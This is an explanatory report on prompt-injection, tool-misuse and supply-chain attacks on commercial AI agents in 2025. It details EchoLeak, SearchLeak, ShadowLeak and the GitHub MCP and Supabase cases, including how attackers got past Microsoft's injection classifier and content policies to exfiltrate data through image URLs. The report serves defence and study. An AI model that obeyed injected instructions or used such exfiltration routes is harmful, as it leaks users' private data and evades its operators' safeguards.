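# Prompt injection, tool misuse and supply-chain attacks on AI agents in commercial use, 2025

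## What AI agents could read and do in 2025

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so the company that builds an agent connects the model to software that can search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command on a computer when the model outputs a request to do so. During 2025 the large AI companies built agents into coding tools, browsers and office assistants for ordinary customers. Security researchers and attackers soon showed that a stranger who got text into an agent's input could sometimes control what the agent did next. Agents also caused harm by misusing their tools with no attacker involved, and other harm came from tampered software that agents or their users installed.

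### The agent loop

When a user asks an AI office assistant whether any urgent email has arrived today, the assistant's software first assembles the model's context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. The window contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, and the user's question, but no email yet. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, one that lists messages) and supplies the details (unread, received today). Ordinary software runs the request using the user's own access to the mailbox and adds the result, a list of senders and subject lines, to the context window below the question.

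The model then runs again over everything in the window. One subject line mentions a contract, so the model produces another call to open that message. The software adds the message's text to the window, and the model runs a third time. The loop stops when the model outputs an answer for the user with no further tool call. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

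In this basic loop, the software that opens the mailbox has no record of why the model made the call. A call prompted by the user's question looks the same as one prompted by a sentence in an email, and both run with the user's permissions.

### Why a stranger's text can redirect an agent

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this task in a public attack competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attackers could write part of a fake marketing email in the simulated mailbox. In a successful attack, the agent marked a message about a critical deadline as read, left it out of the summary and gave the user a report that looked normal.

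Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against the wishes of its user or operator. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as a customer might do with a shop's chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker places it in material that the agent reads during its task, such as a web page, an email or a file. The victim is then usually the person who asked for the task. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

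Indirect injection works because a model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the marketing email. Markers show where each part begins, and companies train their models to give the developer's and user's words priority over anything inside a tool result. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing outside the model enforces it. An attacker can also imitate the markers. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) planted instructions in short passages that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to answer questions about. A plain instruction took over the answer in 37% of cases. This rose to 97% when imitation markers around the instruction made the passage look as if a new request from the user had begun.

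Older systems had a related fault, which engineers fixed. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could operate the switch. A new standard removed the fault in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier on Security, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command before any outside text arrives.

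Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison leads web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to rank instructions, or label parts of its input as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. The disagreement is mostly about the name, since Willison also thinks that no reliable prevention exists. But it matters in practice, because a team that expects a patch will build a different product from one that expects some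 attacks to succeed.

### Prompt injection, tool misuse and supply-chain compromise

Prompt injection enters through text and works when the model fails to separate its user's wishes from everyone else's. Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent has permission to use. It can happen without an attacker. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder has misused a file tool, and the breadth of its permission is as much at fault as the model's mistake. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker enters through software, tools or services that the victim obtains from someone else, and the failure is misplaced trust in the supplier. Malicious code in an installed package runs with the agent's permissions even if the model makes no mistake and reads no hostile text.

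Agents widen this last route because they choose some of their own suppliers while they work. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows a tool from selection to use. The agent first matches the task against tools' descriptions, so an attacker can write a description that gets a malicious tool chosen. Models also sometimes generate names of packages that do not exist, predictably enough that an attacker can register those names in advance. The software then loads the tool's code, which may contain a hidden backdoor or pull in a bad component during installation. Even a legitimate tool can do damage in use if the agent has broader access than the task needs. The paper also counts retrieved documents as part of the supply chain, which reflects how much agents depend on outside text but makes most indirect injections supply-chain attacks by definition.

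One attack can combine prompt injection, tool misuse and a supply-chain compromise. Dehghantanha describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project, copies it and opens its introductory file, where an attacker has planted an instruction to download and run a program. If the assistant complies, it misuses a permitted command tool to follow an instruction that came with a stranger's software. Blocking the tool's access to unknown internet addresses would stop the download even if the injection succeeded.

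### The releases of 2025

Agents gained much of their new access to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. Anyone can write a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent's software connects to the server and requests its list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The software puts the descriptions in the model's context window, and the model chooses a tool. The software then sends the model's tool call to the server and adds the reply to the context window. A third party can therefore write text that the model reads in both the tool's description and its results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support in April.

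The main products arrived in this order.

| 2025 | Release | What became readable | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Operator (OpenAI), an agent with a browser on OpenAI's servers | Any web page, as an image of the screen | Clicking, typing, filling in forms |
| February | Claude Code (Anthropic); a preview of agent mode in GitHub Copilot | A programmer's project files and the output of commands | Editing files and running commands |
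| April to June | Google Workspace connection in Claude; wider connectors in ChatGPT | Mail, calendars and stored documents | Searching private material and combining it with web research |
| July | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Web pages and connected accounts in one session | Browsing, running code and producing files within one task |
| July to October | Browser agents: Comet (Perplexity), Claude for Chrome (Anthropic), ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Pages in the user's own browser, signed-in accounts included | Acting inside those accounts |
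| November | Antigravity (Google), a coding tool | A code workspace together with web pages | Editing code, running commands and sending a second agent to browse |

Browser agents brought the largest change for ordinary users. Operator ran in a separate browser that started with none of the user's logins, but an agent in the user's own browser can start out signed in to their bank, email and employer's systems.

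Context windows grew in the same months, although Google had already offered a window of a million tokens in 2024. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) lists input limits of 1 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, 400,000 for GPT-5 and 2 million for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, enough for a fair-sized code base or many months of correspondence. A larger window lets more material influence an agent's next action, though it doesn't add to the kinds of action the agent can take.

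Prompt injection predates all of these products. Willison's list of commercial systems in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and has thirteen entries from before 2025. The 2025 releases mainly expanded what an injected instruction could reach.

Adoption figures are less precise than the product dates. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Singla and colleagues in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" can mean a trial by one team, so the 62% figure is better read as a measure of interest than as the share of companies whose agents had access to live systems. Product releases continued in 2026, and Willison records that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which he calls very powerful and extraordinarily confusing, on 9 July.

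### Long contexts, long sessions and stored memory

A large context window can hold more text from strangers alongside more private text. A hostile email exposes little else if the assistant handles one email at a time. But when the assistant holds a month of mail, the attachments and a dozen web pages in the same context, any paragraph can affect how it handles the rest.

Long sessions expose agents to more attack attempts. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working environments, points out that moderate attack success rates add up as agents act more often. If an attack works once in a hundred exposures and each exposure is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real exposures are not independent, since a model that resists a given text once will probably resist it again. The true figure would therefore be lower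 for one repeated attack, but closer to 63% if the attacker varies the text.

People also check less often. Many agent products display a log of every tool call, but Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, so an attack stays hidden if the final answer shows no sign of it. The trend in 2026 was towards fewer interruptions. Anthropic made "auto mode", which skips most requests for user approval, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

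Injected instructions can outlast a session if an agent stores them in memory. Some assistants save notes about the user or earlier tasks and load them into later context windows. If an agent reads a hostile document and saves the attacker's instruction in a note, that note can be loaded weeks later, when the document is gone and the text looks like the agent's own record. Jiang and colleagues cite an attack, MINJA, that planted such records through ordinary queries, without access to the memory store, and succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average.

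There is little evidence on whether length in itself makes a model easier to redirect. In the cleanest comparison, Phan and colleagues took 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer, and had another model expand the passages to about 4,000 words on the same topic while keeping the sentence that gave the answer. They then planted the same five kinds of injection in both versions. Without defences, the added length had almost no effect on average attack success, which went from 87.2% to 87.4% on one model, from 70.5% to 75.5% on another and from 76.5% to 73.5% on the third.

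Some defences did much worse on long passages. A reminder to ignore instructions in the data let through 43% of attacks on short passages and 81% on long ones, and a general warning about malicious content let through 51% and 80%. Repeating the user's question after the passage worked slightly better on the long versions. Position may explain the difference, because the reminder comes before the passage and is further from the end as the passage grows, while the repeated question always comes last. The test covered question answering on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). 4,000 words would fill less than 1% of a million-token window.

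*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but more severe failure. Attacks on a model trained to resist injection succeeded nearly 0% of the time in earlier short tests, but 100% of the time when it reviewed long synthetic research papers. The tasks also differed from those in the earlier tests, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone. Reviewing a paper that contains its own favourable verdict may be harder than the earlier tasks.

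*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks. Attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps in ordinary, unattacked runs (a correlation of about 0.50). Within any one model, however, attacks were no more successful in longer runs (about 0.00). Something else about the models that take more steps probably explains the difference between models.

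*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini followed injected instructions less often when they appeared later in a run. It followed an instruction in the first tool result in 12 of 20 trials, in the second in 4 and in the third in 2. Most of the decline arose because the agent finished before it reached the injected text, which an agent with a longer task would have gone on to read. Among the runs that did reach the text, the counts were 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7, too few to establish a trend.

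Attackers can also exploit long sessions by steering an agent gradually over many turns. In *AgentLAB* (2026), such attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 79.9% of cases, compared with 62.5% for a single injected message. Neither type of attack succeeded against Claude 4.5.

Safety filters, the separate models that screen text for dangerous content, weaken as inputs get longer. *LongGuard* (2026) found that their detection of unsafe text fell by about 50 percentage points on average as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, mainly because harmless material diluted the unsafe part. *When Refusals Fail* found that padding changed how often models refused harmful tasks, but not always in the same direction. Grok 4 Fast refused about half as often at 200,000 tokens as at the start, while GPT-4.1-nano refused considerably more. Neither study measured injection. On present evidence, length weakens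 the defences around a model more than it weakens the model's own resistance, but nobody appears to have published a matched test of commercial agents at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

In June 2025 Willison gave users a rule for spotting dangerous combinations without judging how well a model resists attacks. He called it the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it away. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration, and it can be hard to notice. For example, when software loads an image from a web address, the owner of that address receives the request, including any stolen text the agent has written into the address.

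A single email tool can give an agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the inbox. Willison also describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, in which hidden text on a web page led the tool to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browsing agent. Of a group of similar cases, he notes that vendors usually fixed the flaw promptly by blocking the route the data took out. The group includes EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Such fixes work when one company controls the product, but with MCP, users combine tools from several sources and no vendor oversees the combination.

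The trifecta describes theft, but other kinds of harm don't require all three of its conditions. The agent that marked a deadline email as read sent nothing to the attacker, and an agent can delete a database without sending data anywhere. An older idea in computer security also covers these cases. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

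Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its owner, with no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the output. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore can't direct output there.

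An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but capabilities protect it less well. They can keep an agent away from files its task does not require, but an email assistant legitimately has the right to read and send mail, and the model itself selects which text in its context window to act on. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. He favours a rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an email assistant from sending a message or opening a private file on its own after reading a stranger's email, removing much of what customers wanted the assistant to do.

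## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account.

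Some web pages credit the discovery to a later paper, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Reddy and Gujral wrote this case study at George Washington University, and it appeared in November 2025 in the symposium series of AAAI, a scholarly society for AI. They worked from published material and state that they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments.

### How the email reached the model

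Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context window before the model answers. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. A question about parental leave could therefore bring a stranger's email into the same context window as internal personnel documents.

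Copilot's access controls are meant to keep people from seeing restricted material by checking what the employee may read. Employees may read their own mail, so the attacker's message passed the check, which didn't consider who had written it.

The attacker also needed the search to pick this email out of thousands. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and select the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email has a single embedding, so only a few questions would bring it up. Ravia describes two ways around this, which he calls RAG spraying. The attacker can send many emails, or send one long email that the system splits into separately indexed chunks.

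Aim Labs first considered repeating the same text with small changes to its characters, which a language model can read past but which alter the embedding. The team tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it chose a simpler method. It wrote a long email with sections on staff matters such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the same instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

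"Zero-click" therefore means that the employee never had to open the email or click a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot something. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume, in describing the attack, that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Copilot scanned mail in the background and acted on the message, which doesn't fit Ravia's account of retrieval.

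### Past Microsoft's injection classifier

Microsoft screened retrieved text with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. The company calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and its XPIA classifier should have recognised the instructions and kept the email away from the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. This wording disguised the instructions, although press reports described them as hidden.

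Business email is full of requests to compile, check and pass on information, so a classifier strict enough to stop this message would probably also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers.

Microsoft sells a classifier of this type called Prompt Shields, which Zarfati (2024) introduced as a preview in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*. In July 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) described Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Microsoft says it therefore designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm. Where it can, it uses deterministic defences, which are fixed rules that block a particular outcome whatever the model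 writes.

In EchoLeak, two deterministic defences failed to keep the model's answer from reaching the attacker because each rule covered fewer cases than its designers needed.

### Out through an image and a Microsoft service

The email instructed the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context window and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the chat window. If the employee's browser requested that address, the attacker's server would receive the item.

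Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. The answers use Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into formatted text. In a Markdown link, the address usually comes directly after the link text, but in the reference style it is on a separate line. Microsoft's filter recognised only the usual form, so a reference-style link stayed in the answer. This gave Aim Labs a working attack, but the employee still had to click the link.

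Unlike a link, an image needs no click, because the browser loads it automatically. The filter also missed images written in Markdown's reference style. However, the browser blocked the request because Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's domain was not on it.

The policy's list of allowed domains included many of Microsoft's own, so the researchers looked for a service on one of them that would fetch an outside address from its own server. They found one in SharePoint, but it required the employee to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service didn't require this. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server then requested the attacker's address with the stolen item in it. This didn't violate the policy, which controls only the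 browser, because the browser had contacted only Microsoft.

Copilot's source references might still have alerted the employee, since they normally show which emails contributed to an answer. The email contained a request that its recipient never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the references. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image.

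The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context window. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, lists the whole chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. In the published version, however, the employee's questions, not the attacker, determined which files Copilot fetched, and the model picked out what looked most sensitive.

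Aim's two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. On the question-and-answer page, Aim says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email, and it attributes the exposure to the default configuration. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped Copilot from reading the email, but employees could not have asked Copilot about messages from customers or suppliers.

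### Five months from report to disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further related problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, it completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim withheld its research until both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss said the time Microsoft took was very much on the high side, partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

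According to the official record reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher because the company assumed that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data as well as disclose it. The scoring system, CVSS, is poorly suited to flaws of this kind.

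EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw with no known victims. Three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the record, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the service ran on Microsoft's servers and the attack kept its source out of the answer. But Microsoft was well placed to check, because any stolen data would have passed through Teams.

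### "LLM scope violation" and the claim to be first

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what it saw as the core of the attack. Ravia defined it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the organisation should have no influence over its internal data. Copilot was an example of what Hardy had earlier called a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

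Ravia hopes that a new term, narrower than "prompt injection", will help engineers develop specific protections for AI products. "Buffer overflow" covers many software faults, and naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it. Aim also had a commercial interest in the new category, because it was offering customers a guardrail against scope violations.

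Willison (2025) rejected the term on the day of disclosure because he considered the pattern ordinary prompt injection that needed no name of its own. But the term does express a rule that designers can apply: external text must not determine which internal data appears in an answer. Enforcing the rule is harder, because an ordinary agent keeps no record of which passage led the model to select a given item.

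Willison also called EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in "a dozen different products". His running list, *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, supports this: by June 2024 it covered ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat. These attacks typically sent the data out in the address of an image, without the user clicking anything.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had also leaked data by a similar route. In *Microsoft Copilot*, the security blog Embrace The Red describes an attack reported to Microsoft in early 2024. An email or shared document took control of Copilot, which then searched the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), the attack required the employee to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

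Whether Aim's claim to be first holds depends on how broadly it is stated. Its page advertises the first "weaponizable zero-click attack chain on an AI agent". The more detailed version, that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no particular behaviour from the victim and to leave unrestricted what could be stolen, is plausible. NotebookLM's users had to add the hostile document themselves, and an attack on Slack's assistant in August 2024 reached its victims through search but needed a click. With EchoLeak, a stranger could deliver the hostile text by email, and Copilot then retrieved it and sent out data automatically.

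EchoLeak was only a demonstration, and researchers had already taken private code out of GitLab's assistant, Duo, in another demonstration published in May 2025. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker's prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system.

### SearchLeak and the limits of the fix

Microsoft appears to have closed the original EchoLeak attack chain, since none of the later accounts cited here describes the email working after May 2025. Microsoft has published little about how it did this, but Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot began to strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. In its July 2025 account, Microsoft says it responds to each report by protecting against the general class of issue, "including variants".

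A flaw disclosed a year later tests that claim. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers attacked Copilot's enterprise search page. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing search text. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as an instruction and carried it out at once. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line, which contained a security code, into the address of an image.

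Microsoft also had a filter that wrapped each finished answer in markup so the browser would show image code as plain text. But the page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the wrapping took effect. The content security policy blocked the attacker's domain but allowed Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own server.

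| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer, disclosure | Aim Labs, June 2025 | Varonis, June 2026 |
| Source of the instructions | A stranger's email, which Copilot retrieved | Search text inside a link |
| Employee's part | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link |
| Why the image loaded | The filter missed one notation | The browser acted before the filter |
| Service that passed the data on | Teams | Bing |
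| Microsoft's CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 |

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the notice for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), reports no exploitation and confirms that Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

SearchLeak ends the same way as EchoLeak, with a trusted Microsoft service fetching whatever address it receives. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Checking every service on that list for the behaviour found in Teams would probably have revealed it in Bing's image search too. Microsoft may have done this and missed it, but either way, the fix for EchoLeak did not eliminate this class of vulnerability.

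SearchLeak is a weaker test of the first half of EchoLeak, in which outside text directed Copilot towards private data. Its instructions arrived in place of the employee's own query, so a perfect barrier between outside email and internal files would not have stopped it. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports a closer case from October 2025, in which the researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in a spreadsheet. When a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the spreadsheet, Copilot followed the hidden instructions instead and put recent emails into a diagram that leaked them when clicked. Outside text could therefore still direct Copilot towards private data five months after the EchoLeak repair.

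Other companies had publicly made the same mistakes. According to Willison's list, GitLab Duo's filter also failed while an answer was still streaming, a year before SearchLeak. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that the policy protecting Salesforce's Agentforce still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed. They registered the domain and received customer data there.

Reddy and Gujral rate eight possible defences against each step of EchoLeak. They expect strict content policies, lists of permitted addresses and human approval to stop the automatic leak, but not labels on untrusted text. These ratings are judgements, although the paper mentions "our tests". SearchLeak shows that a content policy fails if even one permitted domain will forward a request. Varonis recommends checking lists of permitted domains for services that forward requests, and sanitising answers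 before the browser displays any part of them.

Some companies removed the route by which data could leak instead of filtering it. Amazon stopped one of its assistants from displaying links, and Mistral restricted images in its chatbot. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages, but not from addresses the model has composed itself. This blocks the usual way of sending out stolen text, which is to attach it to a web address, though Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

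Even if an assistant is barred from composing web addresses, it can still leak a small amount of data. In 2024 the researcher Michael Bargury showed an attack in which Copilot consulted internal files to answer a yes-or-no question about Microsoft's earnings, then offered the user one of two ordinary links, depending on the answer. Neither address contained private data, but if the user had clicked the link, the owner of the two pages would have learned which answer Copilot had found.

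Rules for the chat window also don't stop an agent from leaking data by visiting websites itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own servers, so it may have left no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, the month EchoLeak was disclosed, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

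## The GitHub connector: a public bug report that exposed private code

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which are collections of files with a record of every change. The owner can keep a repository private or make it public. In a public repository, any GitHub user can file an issue, usually a bug report or a request, and anyone can read the pull requests, which are proposed changes to the files. GitHub also publishes an MCP server, or connector, that lets an agent read repositories and issues and open pull requests for a user.

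Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue filed by a stranger made an agent publish information from its user's private repositories. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company demonstrated the attack in May 2025 on a test account they had set up.

### From the issue to the private repositories

The test account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The researchers connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. The connector had the account owner's access, which covered all the repositories.

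The attacker wrote the hostile issue to look like a fan's suggestion. In it, the attacker claimed that the game's author deserved more recognition and did not care about privacy, and asked for a section about the author based on the README files of all the author's repositories. The owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues.

| Step | What allowed it | Did the owner want it? |
|---|---|---|
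| A stranger files an issue | GitHub accepts issues from any user in a public repository | Yes, as a way to receive bug reports |
| The agent reads the issue | The owner's access token covers the public repository | Yes |
| The agent reads the private repositories | The same token covers them | No |
| The agent opens a public pull request containing what it found | The same token permits pull requests | No |
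| The stranger reads the pull request | Anyone can read a public repository | No |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. None of this was program code, but the token gave the agent the same access to the code. The owner did not have to accept the pull request for the leak to happen. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the pull request was visible to everyone as soon as the agent opened it.

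GitHub's permission check and the connector both worked correctly. The check compares each request with the rights of the account behind it, and the owner may read the private repositories and open pull requests. As in any basic agent loop, neither the check nor the connector had a record of what the owner had asked for. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says, "Everything here is working as designed". Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability in the connector, but also says that the connector's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the code.

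The demonstration shows the attack was possible, but Invariant Labs gives no success rate. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. The researchers believe many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though they offer no figures. Invariant Labs, which was selling a competing product, also reports that many ready-made injection detectors missed the attack, but it doesn't name them.

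### The Supabase support ticket

A few weeks later a team at General Analysis showed a similar attack on Supabase, a company that provides databases for applications, which Willison summarised on 6 July 2025. In their example, a business keeps its customers' support tickets in the same database as its access tokens for other services. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, to list the latest tickets. One ticket, filed by the attacker, contains instructions to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent follows them, and the attacker can then read the tokens.

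The database had row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see or change. *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by the security vendor Pomerium, describes three roles. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access the sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a third role that was exempt from the row rules. A support worker who obeyed the hostile ticket could not have opened the table of tokens, but the agent could, because it was reading the customer's text with a developer's privileges.

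Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security but accepted that the agent in the demonstration had higher privileges. This is correct, but row-level security could not protect the tokens because the agent's role was exempt from it. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

### Why separate approval of each tool fails

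If an agent can only read issues, hostile text in them can do little more than make it give its user a bad answer. If it can also read private files and open public pull requests, it meets the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Someone who reviewed each tool separately would find nothing wrong, and a permission check that judges each call separately misses the problem for the same reason.

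Willison notes that most earlier attacks of this kind depended on users combining several connectors, but the GitHub and Supabase connectors each provided every capability needed. In Supabase's case, a single tool that ran database queries could read the ticket, read the tokens and write the reply.

The dangerous tools can also come from different makers. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a test on Visual Studio Code, a code editor with its own agent. The agent read a hostile issue through the GitHub connector, then used one built-in tool to read a GitHub token stored on the programmer's computer and another to send it to an outside website. The editor required approval for every connector call but not for reading files, and a faulty check treated the attacker's address as trusted. The developers corrected the check, and the editor now requires approval before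 it opens a new address. The faulty check was an ordinary programming error, and Invariant Labs' demonstration involved no such error.

### What each remedy blocks, and what it costs

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Its software compares the agent's calls and blocks any that name a second repository. Under this rule, Claude would still have read the issue in the demonstration but could not have opened the private repositories, whether or not it recognised the attack. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans repositories, such as changing a shared library and then updating the programs that use it. It doesn't prevent harm inside a single repository, and it would not have protected the token on the programmer's computer.

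A separate token for each repository gives similar protection, and GitHub enforces the limit whatever application the owner uses. But the owner has to predict which repositories a task will need and replace the token when the task changes. Invariant Labs recommends least privilege but considers fixed token permissions too rigid for agents. The database equivalent is a role that can access only the ticket tables.

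A commenter in the online discussion *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) proposed separating the work as well as the permissions. One model context would read the tickets, another would query the database, and ordinary code between them would enforce the rules. The commenter acknowledged that Cursor users could not set this up because Cursor had only one context.

Read-only access prevents the agent from using the same connector to publish what it finds. *Supabase MCP*, a copy of the connector's documentation, explains that read-only mode runs queries as a database user without permission to write. A deceived model therefore can't override the restriction. The mode also disables tools for changing the database's structure, deploying functions and creating test branches, and developers may have installed the connector to use those tools.

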